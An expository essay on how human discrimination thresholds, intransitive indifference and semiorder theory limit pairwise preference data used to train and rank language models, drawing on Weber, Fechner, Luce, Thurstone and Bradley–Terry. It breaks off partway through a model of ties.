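# Human discrimination thresholds, intransitive indifference and the limits of comparative feedback

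## What happens when someone compares two nearly identical AI outputs?

In comparative feedback, a judge sees two outputs of an AI system and says which is better. Developers use the answers to train and rank language models. But judges can't notice very small differences in quality, and a judge who sees no difference between a first and second output, or between the second and a third, may still notice one between the first and third. Psychologists have studied such limits since the 1830s, and in the 1950s mathematicians began to work out how they affect preference orderings.

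Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to sleep better, and it produces two candidate answers. Both advise a fixed bedtime and a dark, quiet bedroom, and they match word for word except that one adds "no coffee after lunch" and the other adds "no coffee late in the day". The "after lunch" version is probably a little more useful, since it gives a clearer cutoff. If so, it has a slightly higher latent value, which is the quality an output is assumed to have on a given scale, whether or not a judge can see it. The difference between two latent values is the gap, which is tiny here.

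### From a click to a trained model

An annotator, a person a developer pays to judge outputs, sees the question with the two answers side by side. If the screen has no button for a tie, the annotator must name a winner, which is called a forced choice. Suppose the annotator hesitates and clicks on "after lunch". The click is stored as a dataset row with the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The row looks the same whether the annotator felt sure or guessed.

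*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process around this click into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to answer questions. Next, the developer collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which rates how good an answer is with a single number. The reward model is usually a modified copy of the same language model, and it is trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Finally, the language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to read these answers. The click on "after lunch", pooled with many thousands of others, has made the finished model slightly more likely to tell people when to stop drinking coffee.

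Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the same annotator choices but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers also train on rewards that don't depend on an annotator's opinion. Comparisons are mostly used for what Lambert describes as style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Annotators judging these qualities can expect close calls, especially when both answers come from the same model.

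Unlike a mark out of ten, a comparison needs no shared scale. One annotator may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five, and the same annotator may mark more harshly at some times of day than at others. Marks might also fail to separate the two sleep answers, since most people would probably give both an eight. A more important advantage of comparisons is that annotators don't have to describe an ideal answer. Lambert traces the technique to problems that people find hard to specify, such as their own preferences, which are often impossible to put into words. However, a comparison alone doesn't show how much better the winner is.

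Comparisons have two main uses: training models and ranking them on leaderboards. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. Each vote is about two particular answers, but the site uses it as evidence about the models that wrote them. For either use, a developer can replace the person with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores outputs.

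### Just noticeable differences

The scientific study of close comparisons began with weights. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist, found that a person's ability to tell two weights apart depends on their ratio and not on the difference in grams. In modern notation, if S is the size of a stimulus and ΔS the smallest change that a person notices, Weber's law reads

ΔS = kS

where k is a constant, the Weber fraction. For weights k is about one fortieth. Someone holding 40 grams notices the change to 41, but someone holding 80 grams needs 82. The extra gram that was enough in the first case passes unnoticed in the second. The quantity ΔS is the just noticeable difference. Since people near their limit are right on some trials and wrong on others, experimenters need a convention for fixing it, and a common one takes the difference at which a judge who must choose is right 75% of the time.

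Gustav Fechner, Weber's former student, saw in this a way to measure sensation itself. Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*, dates the idea to 22 October 1850. Nobody can put a ruler against a feeling of heaviness, but an experimenter can count how many just noticeable differences separate it from no feeling at all. If every just noticeable difference feels equally large, the count is a measurement. The result, which Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics*, published in 1860, is that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

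sensation = c · log(S / S₀)

Here c is a constant and S₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can sense. Under the formula, increasing a stimulus by the same ratio always increases the sensation by the same amount. Fechner explained the formula with a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11 raises the logarithm by about 0.0414, and so does going from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100.

Textbooks often combine the two results as "the Weber–Fechner law". In 2021 the psychologist Algom objected in *The Weber–Fechner Law* that they are logically independent. Weber's law gives the smallest change that a person can detect, but not how large that change feels. Fechner had to assume that a just noticeable difference between heavy weights feels as large as one between light weights. Weber's law also doesn't always hold exactly. The fraction k often changes at low intensities, and for loudness ΔS grows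 slightly more slowly than S, roughly as S to the power 0.8 or 0.9.

Judges comparing AI outputs also have a threshold, written δ, which is the gap in quality below which they cannot reliably say which of two outputs is better. A pair whose gap is at or below δ is a near-tie. There are two reasons to be careful about applying Weber's formula to these comparisons.

Text comes in discrete units. Algom points out that Weber's law does not apply to written numbers, because any young child can tell 3 from 4 perfectly and no smaller step exists. An annotator can likewise see that "after lunch" and "late in the day" are different phrases, but the difference in how good they are may fall below the threshold.

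A balance can settle which of two weights is heavier, but there is often no such instrument for the quality of an answer. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, describes the resulting circularity: researchers can't judge a procedure without knowing what they are measuring, but they need the procedure to find that out. Fechner could at least tie sensations to physical stimuli that everyone could inspect. For the tone of a chatbot's reply, analysts infer the latent value largely from the comparisons it is supposed to explain.

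### Luce's coffee cups

Thresholds also matter in economics because standard utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive: a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is indifferent between A and C. Indifference curves depend on this assumption. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped it because people do not discriminate perfectly between levels of utility.

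Luce's coffee example is still the standard illustration of intransitive indifference, and Suzuki (2010) quotes it with its numbers in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube and is therefore indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 2, then between cup 0 and cup 3, and so on up to cup 400. But the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 400, so indifference is not transitive.

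This pattern is intransitive indifference. Suzuki notes that it resembles the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, and credits the economist W. E. Armstrong with making the general point before Luce. The coffee example is a thought experiment, but it assumes only that people have some threshold and that the steps are smaller than it. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* concludes more generally that indifference cannot be transitive wherever just noticeable differences are above zero, and that the standard theory is an idealisation that sets them to zero.

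The cups are consistent with Weber's law. The first step adds 1% to the sugar, and the last adds only about 0.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that the drinker's Weber fraction for sugar is 10%. Each step is then too small to taste, but cup 10 is the first that tastes noticeably sweeter than cup 0, and the 400 steps from one cube to five add up to about 17 just noticeable differences.

The sleep advice could likewise be written in ten versions, each slightly vaguer than the last, from one that names an hour for the final coffee to one that tells the reader to "be sensible". An annotator may have no preference between any two neighbouring versions and still easily prefer the first to the tenth. A developer who checked each revision only against the previous one could approve all nine changes and end up with a clearly worse answer. Luce introduced the semiorder for preferences of this kind. It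 is a relation in which one item is preferred to another exactly when its latent value is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

### Four things a tie can mean

If the annotator's screen does have a button marked "about the same", a click on it can come from four quite different situations.

The answers may be equal in value. This might be true of two versions of the sleep advice that give the same tips in a different order, if the order makes no difference to anyone. Even the most careful judge would not find a winner. If A and B tie in this way, and so do B and C, then A and C also tie.

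The difference in quality may be too small for the judge to detect, as with "after lunch" and "late in the day". One answer is better, but this judge cannot tell which. These are the ties that produce the intransitive indifference Luce described, in which a judge cannot tell A from B or B from C but can tell A from C.

The answers may have qualities that the judge cannot weigh against each other. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one says to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through. An annotator may value both directness and kindness but be unable to say how much of one makes up for less of the other. To distinguish this from a near-tie, an experimenter can improve one answer by more than twice the threshold, δ. If the original pair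 was a near-tie, that answer was at most δ behind, so it is now more than δ ahead and will visibly win. If the judge can see the improvement and still cannot choose, the original pair was not a near-tie.

A judge may also miss a difference by not reading closely. Suppose two answers about sleep each run to a page, and one recommends a dangerous dose of a sleeping pill in its sixth paragraph. An annotator who skims may well call the pair even. The gap is large, but the evidence for it takes effort to find or is hard to notice, which makes this a hidden difference. A slower reading, or a reader who knows about medicines, would reveal it.

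Any count of declared ties therefore mixes these together. Removing the tie option does not help to separate them, because an annotator with no basis for choosing still has to pick an answer, and may do so at random or out of a habit of favouring the longer answer or the one on the left.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Turning a heap of clicks into scores takes a model of how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already devised an equivalent method for chess tournaments in the 1920s. The model gives each item a score s, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

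P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the "after lunch" answer scores 1.2 and the "late in the day" answer scores 1.0, the difference is 0.2. The model then predicts that 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%, of annotators will pick "after lunch". Scores of 7.2 and 7.0 would give the same prediction.

In practice developers work backwards from the clicks to find the scores that make those clicks most probable. A steady 55–45 split becomes a score difference of 0.2, and a 50–50 split becomes no difference. This method still uses Fechner's idea of measuring how far apart two things are by how often people confuse them. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone had used paired comparisons to extend that idea from weights and lights to attitudes and preferences.

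The formula in this basic form has no outcome for a tie and no threshold, so any difference in score, however small, moves the probability off one half. Horan (2018) notes in *Threshold Luce Rules* that Luce proposed two different theories of imperfect discrimination in the late 1950s. The 1956 theory is the one with the coffee cups. The other appeared in a 1959 book, which is why many writers call the formula above the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The two theories predict different choices if someone repeatedly offered the drinker cups 0 and 1 and insisted on a choice. With a strict threshold and no other reason to favour either cup, the drinker would take each about half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the drinker would take cup 0 very slightly more often, and enough repetitions would reveal the preference.

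## What kind of order remains when indifference is not transitive?

A semiorder describes one judge, one scale of quality and one fixed threshold. Write u(x) for the latent value of output x, and x ≻ y for "x beats y", meaning that the judge can see that x is better. Then

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Two outputs tie when neither beats the other, including when the gap is exactly δ. Real judges lose accuracy gradually as the gap shrinks, but assuming a sharp cutoff lets us work out exactly what a threshold does to a set of comparisons.

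Nobody can observe the latent values directly. A developer has only a record of which outputs beat which, and has to work out whether some set of values and a threshold could have produced it.

### Three axioms and a theorem

Luce answered with axioms that mention only the judge's verdicts. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified them to three, for which Suzuki gives convenient names. For any outputs w, x, y and z:

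- Irreflexivity: x ≻ x never holds. No output beats itself.
- Intervality: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x. Given two winning pairs, at least one of the winners also beats the other pair's loser.
- Semitransitivity: if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y. Given a chain of two wins, any other output either loses to the top of the chain or beats the bottom.

Any judge who follows the threshold rule satisfies these axioms. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. If the verdicts satisfy all three axioms, each output x can be assigned a number u(x) such that x beats y exactly when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ. Any positive δ will do, because multiplying δ and all the values by the same positive factor leaves every verdict unchanged.

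The theorem can fail for infinite sets. It fails, for example, when each output in an infinite sequence beats the one before it and a single further output beats them all. Each output's number must exceed the previous one's by more than δ, so no finite number is high enough for the output that beats them all. *Unit representation of semiorders I* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) shows that this is the only obstacle for countably infinite sets. It can't arise in a real dataset, because real datasets are finite.

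A fixed threshold can also represent a just noticeable difference that changes with the level of utility, as Luce's version allows, if the scale is chosen suitably. For the coffee drinker with a Weber fraction of 10%, the threshold in grams grows with the amount of sugar, but on a logarithmic scale it is log 1.1 everywhere. However, a semiorder doesn't allow two outputs of equal value to have different thresholds, as they might if one were much harder to read.

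### Two patterns that cannot occur

Each of the longer axioms rules out one arrangement of four outputs.

In the 2+2 pattern, w beats x and y beats z, but every comparison between the two pairs is a tie. A threshold judge can't produce this pattern, because at least one comparison between the pairs must be a win. If z is no better than x, then w beats z, because w is more than δ above x and so also more than δ above z. If z is better than x, then y beats x by the same reasoning.

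In the 3+1 pattern, w beats x, x beats y, and a fourth output z ties with all three. This pattern cannot occur when the threshold is a fixed δ. Each win requires a gap of more than δ, so w must be more than 2δ above y. But z ties with both w and y, so it must lie within δ of each, which puts w and y at most 2δ apart.

These are the only patterns a developer has to look for once preference is known to be a partial order, meaning that it is transitive and no output beats itself. Scott and Suppes point out that anyone can check for a semiorder by taking the items four at a time. For 100 outputs, that means 4,950 comparisons and about 3.9 million groups of four, which a computer can check quickly. A violation would show that the verdicts don't come from one scale with one threshold. The judge might be weighing several qualities, for example, or might have made mistakes.

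### Weak orders and interval orders

Standard utility theory uses a weak order, in which ties are transitive and the outputs fall into tiers, with everything in a higher tier beating everything in a lower one. Every weak order is also a semiorder, since its tiers can be placed more than δ apart, but most semiorders are not weak orders. If we ignore which output is which, there are 42 semiorders on five outputs, and only 16 of them are weak orders.

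In an interval order, each output has an interval on the scale instead of a point, and x beats y when x's interval lies entirely above y's. A semiorder is the special case in which all the intervals have the same length, since the threshold rule amounts to giving each output x the interval from u(x) to u(x) + δ.

| Kind of order | x beats y when | Patterns that cannot occur |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | u(x) > u(y) | 2+1 (an output that ties with both members of a winning pair) |
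| Semiorder | u(x) > u(y) + δ | 2+2 and 3+1 |
| Interval order | the bottom of x's interval is above the top of y's | 2+2 |

Suppose an annotator compares three plainly written answers about sleep and prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A fourth answer is full of pharmacological terms, and the annotator, who can't tell whether it is excellent or useless, calls it a tie with all three. This 3+1 pattern doesn't fit a semiorder, but it does fit an interval order in which the technical answer's interval is long enough to overlap the other three.

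An interval order drawn with unequal lengths may still be a semiorder, because the same verdicts often fit several sets of intervals. According to *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017), an interval order is a semiorder if and only if it can be drawn with no interval containing another, except where the two share an endpoint. *Hereditary Semiorders and Enumeration of Semiorders by Dimension* (2018) gives a practical test, which is to draw the intervals with as few endpoints as possible and look for one that extends past another at both ends. In that drawing, the plain answers are the points 1, 2 and 3, and the technical answer runs from 1 to 3. It extends past the answer at 2 on both sides, so the verdicts are not a semiorder. If the only plain answers were at 1 and 2 and the technical one ran from 1 to 2, no interval would extend past another at both ends,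 and a single threshold would explain the verdicts.

### Recovering the order of five outputs

Suppose five outputs, A to E, have latent values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the threshold is 1. Neighbours are 0.6 apart, so the judge can't distinguish A from B, B from C, C from D or D from E. Outputs two or more places apart differ by at least 1.2, so the judge can tell which is better. Of the ten possible comparisons, four are ties and six are wins.

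| Output | Latent value (hidden) | Beats | Loses to | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2.4 | A, B, C | none | 3 |
| D | 1.8 | A, B | none | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | A | E | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | none | D, E | −2 |
| A | 0 | none | C, D, E | −3 |

The ten verdicts give the full order E, D, C, B, A, even though every neighbouring pair is a tie. C beats A but only ties with B, so B must rank above A. C ranks above B because C beats A and B doesn't. D ranks above C because D beats B and C doesn't, and E ranks above D because E beats C and D doesn't.

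The general rule defines an induced weak order, which Bouyssou and Pirlot call the trace. Write x ≿ y if, for every output z,

- whenever y ≻ z, also x ≻ z; and
- whenever z ≻ x, also z ≻ y.

x ranks at least as high as y (x ≿ y) if x beats everything that y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. If x ≿ y and y ≿ x, the two beat the same items and lose to the same items, and Scott and Suppes treat them as perfect substitutes. This condition is much stricter than a tie, since A and B tie but are not perfect substitutes.

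The axioms prevent this rule from giving conflicting answers, with one output favouring x and another favouring y. Suppose x beats p and y doesn't, while y beats q and x doesn't. Then x ≻ p and y ≻ q, but neither winner beats the other's loser, which intervality forbids. Intervality also forbids one output from beating x but not y while another beats y but not x. In the remaining case, x beats some p that y doesn't beat, but loses to some q that y doesn't lose to. Then q ≻ x ≻ p, and y neither loses to q nor beats p, which semitransitivity forbids. An interval order need not satisfy semitransitivity, so an output with a long interval can look worse than another by its wins and better by its losses. For example, the technical answer about sleep beats nothing and loses to nothing, while the middle plain answer has one win and one loss.

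The records never conflict in a semiorder, so sorting the outputs by wins minus losses gives the induced weak order. This would not have worked if the judge had compared only neighbours, because all four comparisons would have been ties and given the developer no information about the order.

### When third outputs don't help

If all the outputs lie within one threshold of each other, every comparison is a tie. Five outputs with values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same verdicts as five identical ones. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* notes in passing that a varying utility function still fits when there are no strict preferences, provided its range is no wider than δ.

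The method can also fail for a particular pair in a set that is otherwise well spread out. Suppose a sixth output, C*, with value 1.25, joins the five above. Like C, it beats A, loses to E and ties with everything else, so C and C* are perfect substitutes even though C* is slightly better. An output of value 0.22 would separate them, since it lies 1.03 below C* but only 0.98 below C. In general, two tied outputs can be separated only if the set contains another output about one threshold above or below them, within a window as wide as the gap between them. Here the windows run from 0.20 to 0.25 and from 2.20 to 2.25, and a smaller gap would make them narrower and less likely to contain an output by chance.

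Such separations are also fragile. Any threshold from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1.2 would give the same ten verdicts on A to E, but to separate C from C* with the output at 0.22, the judge's threshold must stay between 0.98 and 1.03 throughout.

Since the induced order depends on which other outputs are in the set, removing one output can put others in the same tier. Scott and Suppes note that a set without perfect substitutes can acquire them when it loses a member. Without C, outputs D and E each beat both A and B, but annotators cannot tell A from B or D from E, so the five tiers collapse to two. A developer who discards mediocre outputs to save annotators' time may lose the ability to rank the best ones.

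### What the numbers mean

The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist, but they need not be the latent values. Scott and Suppes's proof includes a method for finding such numbers. It assigns 0 to the worst output and then works upward, giving each output a number more than one threshold above the best output it beats and less than one threshold above the worst output it ties with. For outputs A to E and a threshold of 1, the method gives roughly 0, 0.50, 1.33, 2.13 and 2.97. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 also work, as do 0, 0.1, 1.05, 1.15 and 2.1. In that last set, the gap between B and C is more than nine times the gap between A and B, although the true gaps are equal. All three sets fit the ten verdicts as well as the true values do.

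All the valid sets put the outputs in the same order, with neighbours at most 1 apart and outputs two places apart separated by more than 1. E is therefore more than 2 and at most 4 thresholds above A. In general, a chain of k wins leading down from one output to another shows that their gap is more than kδ, and a chain of m ties between them shows that it is at most mδ. Here E beats C and C beats A, so the lower limit is 2. The shortest chain of ties from E to A runs through D, C and B and has four ties, so the upper limit is 4.

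For a long row of outputs spaced like these, the limits stay about a factor of two apart. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove general bounds of this kind and use the whole numbers with a threshold of 1 to show that the bounds are the tightest possible. In that example, as among the five outputs, each item ties only with its immediate neighbours.

Filling in the scale narrows the estimate of the gap between top and bottom. If there were an output at every hundredth from 0 to 2.4, the longest chain of wins from top to bottom would still have two steps, but a chain of ties could cover the distance in three, going from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 2.4. The gap would then be between 2 and 3 thresholds. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue from the continuous version of this case that utility is "almost unique". If x is between four and five thresholds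 above y, and y is between one and two above z, then x's lead over y is meaningfully larger than y's lead over z.

A weak order ranks items but doesn't determine how far apart they are. The textbook chapter *Construction of Numerical Functions* explains that the numbers representing a simple order, which has no ties, are unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation. Replacing 0, 1, 2 with 0, 1, 1,000, for example, leaves the order unchanged. The same is true of a weak order once its tied items have been merged. In a semiorder, ties limit how far the scale can be stretched, because stretching it too far would turn some of them into wins. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semiorders*, conclude that weak orders are not a successful approximation of semiorders, even though they look like a harmless simplification.

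But counting steps has limits that matter for AI outputs. A developer usually has a handful of answers to a prompt rather than a continuum, so the count may be as loose as it was for A to E. Differences smaller than a threshold remain almost entirely undetermined. Where no chain of ties connects two outputs, the gap between them has no upper limit. If a sixth output, F, beats all five, its value could be 3.5 or 5,000 and the verdicts would be the same. Finally, treating every step as an equal amount of quality repeats Fechner's assumption about just noticeable differences. An annotator who is sensitive to tone might see ten steps between two answers that differ only in politeness, and one step between two that differ in accuracy.

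Another way to learn about distances is to ask directly whether x's lead over y is bigger than z's lead over w. Scott and Suppes also studied these judgments and proved that, unlike semiorders, they can't be tested by checking groups of items of a fixed size. However large the groups, there is a set of judgments that is consistent within every group but doesn't fit any assignment of numbers to all the items.

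### Which inferences are still valid

Strict preference remains transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, intervality implies that either x beats z or y beats itself, and irreflexivity rules out the second. This depends on the threshold being reasonably steady. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) considers a looser rule with two thresholds. There is never a preference when the gap in value is below the lower threshold, and always one when it is above the upper threshold. In between, there may or may not be a preference. Preferences under this rule can't form a cycle, because the preferred output always has the higher value, but they need not be transitive. If the thresholds are 1 and 3, a judge could see two gaps of 1.4 and miss the combined gap of 2.8. This can't happen if the upper threshold is less than twice the lower one, because two visible gaps then always add up to more than the upper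 threshold.

Since wins can't form a cycle, any finite set contains at least one unbeaten output. Among A to E, both D and E are unbeaten. The unbeaten outputs are exactly those within δ of the best one, so a developer who picks any of them loses at most δ in quality. The developer can find one in a single pass by holding one output, comparing it with each of the others in turn, and switching only when the other output wins. The value of the held output never falls, so no rejected output could beat the final one. A developer who also switched on ties could start with E and move through D, C and B to A.

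A chain of comparisons that includes ties can still show which of two outputs is better, if there are enough wins to offset the ties. In a win, the first output's latent value is higher by more than δ. In a tie, it may be lower by up to δ. So if a chain contains more wins than ties, the output at the start beats the one at the end. For example, if E beats C, C ties with D, and D beats B, then E must beat B. If wins and ties are equal in number, the output at the start has the higher latent value, but the judge may not be able to detect the difference. For example, if C beats A and A ties with B, then C is better than B even though the judge rates C and B as tied. If there are more ties than wins, the chain doesn't show which output is better.

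Two habits that are safe with a weak order therefore fail here. One is to treat ties as equivalence classes, putting tied outputs in a tier and letting any member stand for the rest. If every tied pair must share a tier, all five outputs end up in the same one, although six of the ten comparisons have a clear winner. Even a tier of only A and B fails, because C beats A but not B, so A and B can't stand for each other.

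The other is to chain "no worse than" judgments that mean only "not visibly worse than", as the developer did by checking each revision of the sleep advice only against the previous one. Each step can hide a loss of up to δ, and four steps lead from E down to A, which is 2.4 thresholds worse.

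## Is a threshold a sharp cutoff or a gradual loss of accuracy?

In a semiorder, a judge notices every gap above δ and no gap at or below it. The psychometric function, which gives the probability of choosing one output over another for a given gap between them, is then a step. In a forced choice, the judge picks the better output half the time when the gap is δ or smaller, and every time when it is larger. The alternative is a smooth curve that is at 50% only when the gap is zero and rises towards 100% as the gap widens.

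Whether a threshold is a sharp cutoff or a gradual loss of accuracy matters most when a developer repeats a comparison. If all the annotators share a sharp cutoff, the developer can't detect a difference below it, such as the one between Luce's cups 0 and 1, no matter how many votes they collect. If accuracy falls gradually, they can still detect the difference by collecting many votes.

### Weights on a fingertip

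Peirce and Jastrow tested whether a threshold is a sharp cutoff or a gradual loss of accuracy in *On Small Differences in Sensation* in 1885. If there is a least perceptible difference, a person comparing two pressures that differ by less should be wrong as often as right. If mistakes instead come from many small disturbances between the skin and the brain, the person should still be right more often than wrong, by a margin that the normal curve predicts.

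The philosopher Peirce and the psychologist Jastrow were their own subjects. A modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip with a force of 250 grams. An operator behind a screen made the pressure slightly heavier and then lighter again, or the reverse, following the colours of a shuffled pack of cards. The subject had to say which change came first and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

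With changes of 1.5% to 6%, Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 of 1,125 trials, but 62% of those answers were right. Jastrow gave a 0 in 1,123 of 1,975 trials and was right in 70% of them. With changes of 0.5% to 2%, Jastrow gave a 0 for 93% of his answers, and about two thirds of those were right. An annotator with a "same" button would probably have pressed it in all these cases, and the developer would have lost the information in the guesses.

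The number of errors followed the normal curve closely, and Peirce and Jastrow concluded that the threshold was a "false notion". Their evidence has some weaknesses. By their own account, Jastrow had got into the habit of counting the trials of each kind in a set and answering accordingly, which affected the later sessions. They also meant to test differences only down to a size at which the normal curve predicts about 57% right answers, so they would have missed a cutoff below that. No finite experiment can rule out every cutoff, however small. But the results do show that feeling no difference is poor evidence of being unable to detect one.

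### Thurstone's law

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) turned the gradual picture into a method of measurement. Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a judge inspects it. For example, the same handwriting sample looks a little better on some occasions than on others. These impressions follow a normal curve around the item's usual value, S. Their standard deviation, D, is called the item's "discriminal dispersion", and it is large for an ambiguous item. In each comparison, the judge picks whichever item makes the better impression at that moment.

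The difference between two normally distributed impressions is also normally distributed, which gives the law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(D₁² + D₂² − 2rD₁D₂)

Here x₁₂ is the share of votes for item 1, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 75% gives 0.67 and 90% gives 1.28. The correlation r allows for a judge's impressions of the two items being related. It can be positive if a generous mood makes both items seem better than usual, or negative if a very good item makes its rival look worse.

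Thurstone described five versions with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all dispersions are equal and that r is zero. If the dispersion is the unit of measurement, the law becomes

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. If 55% of votes favour "after lunch", x₁₂ is about 0.126 and the gap is about 0.18 units. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

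Thurstone's law of comparative judgment applies primarily to one judge who compares the same pair many times and cannot call the two equal. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each judge votes once, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Votes on a chatbot's tone could well be split this way. Thurstone also assumed that the judge acts on every difference between the two impressions, however slight, but admitted that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences.

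### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% convention doesn't depend on a sharp cutoff. Peirce and Jastrow, who rejected the idea of one, measured sensitivity by the difference at which a person would "err one time out of four". They chose this figure because that difference equals the probable error, the size that a judge's errors exceed half the time. When two weights differ by this amount, the judge's error is too small to change the answer in half the trials, so the answer is right. In the other half, the judge is right by luck half the time, which brings the total to 75%.

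In Case V, 75% accuracy corresponds to a gap of 0.95 units. Requiring 90% would nearly double the threshold, and accepting 60% would cut it by more than half. Saying that two outputs differ by "less than δ" therefore means little without the percentage used to define δ.

Once a percentage is fixed, the semiorder can be redefined in terms of choice probabilities. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, point out that Luce himself later adopted this interpretation. In a 1963 chapter with Eugene Galanter, he called two items indifferent when the probability of choosing either one lies within a fixed band, such as 25% to 75%. In Case V this gives the semiorder of the previous section, with δ equal to 0.95 units. But with this band, x ≻ y means that a judge would choose x more than 75% of the time, which a single choice can't establish.

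### Deciding to call a tie

Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how much evidence the judge wants before answering. For example, an annotator may be asked to choose answer A, answer B or "about the same". Each reading gives the annotator an impression of how much better A is than B, which equals the true gap plus noise. Sensitivity is the size of the true gap relative to the noise. The criterion is how strongly the impression must favour one answer for the annotator to choose it over "about the same".

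Suppose two annotators are equally sensitive, and A is better than B by half a standard deviation of the noise. One annotator has a criterion of 0.2 standard deviations and the other has a criterion of 1.

| Annotator | Chooses A | Chooses B | Calls a tie | Chooses A when ties are not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 0.2 | 62% | 24% | 14% | 69% |
| Criterion 1 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 69% |

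The cautious annotator declares more than four times as many ties, although both annotators see the difference equally well. A developer who used the rate of ties to measure discrimination would wrongly conclude that the cautious annotator was the worse judge. Even if two answers had exactly equal value, the annotator with the low criterion would name a winner 84% of the time.

Jastrow's confidence behaved like a criterion. When he moved from the larger weight differences to the smaller ones, his accuracy for a given difference improved, but his confidence fell sharply. Peirce and Jastrow thought this was because the larger differences were no longer fresh in his memory. Similarly, an annotator who has just compared several very unequal pairs of answers might call a close pair a tie, but pick a winner if the same pair appeared among other close pairs.

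### How many votes it takes

Suppose that a share p of all possible voters would prefer the better answer, and let d be the amount by which p exceeds one half. A developer collects n votes and tests whether the split differs from 50–50. At a significance level of 5%, the test finds a preference by mistake in 5% of cases when there is none. A power of 80% means that it finds a real preference of the given size in 80% of cases. The usual approximation for the number of votes is

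n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²) ≈ 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next table also gives the gap for each share under Case V, as a fraction of the 75% threshold.

| True share preferring the better answer | Gap (in thresholds) | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | about 30 |
| 60% | 0.38 | about 200 |
| 55% | 0.19 | about 785 |
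| 51% | 0.04 | about 19,600 |
| 50.1% | 0.004 | about 2 million |

Since d is squared, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A modest study can detect a gap of one fifth of a threshold, which no single annotator could reliably see, but almost no one could collect enough votes to detect a gap a fiftieth that size.

No number of votes can show that two answers are exactly equal. Morrison's *Triangulating How Things Look* compares this to sorting coins by whether they are biased towards tails. The closer a coin is to fair, the more flips it takes to sort it reliably, and for a perfectly fair coin no finite number is enough. The same applies at any other boundary. If a developer defines a tie as a split between 25% and 75%, a pair whose true split is 74% or 76% will take thousands of votes to classify.

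The calculation also assumes that votes are independent and unbiased. Peirce and Jastrow set "constant errors" aside as irrelevant to their question, but such errors can make the result of a large vote misleading. If two answers are equally good but a slight preference for length leads 51% of annotators to choose the longer one, the developer will find a significant preference about 80% of the time with 19,600 votes. If the better answer would get 51% without this bias, but is shorter and loses two points because of it, it will get 49%. More votes will then only make the developer more certain of the wrong winner. Swapping the answers' positions at random cancels a habit of choosing the one on the left, but not a preference for longer answers.

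The developer may not know which way the bias runs. Suppose the wording of the instructions shifts the result by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This adds as much uncertainty as chance does in a sample of 2,500 votes, and collecting more votes doesn't reduce it. The developer can therefore never reach the precision of 19,600 independent votes, which is needed to detect a 51% preference. In practice, repeating the comparison reveals only differences larger than the biases the voters share.

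### Two models with ties

In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added a tie option to the Bradley–Terry model. Write σ(z) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z). Their model is

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j − τ)

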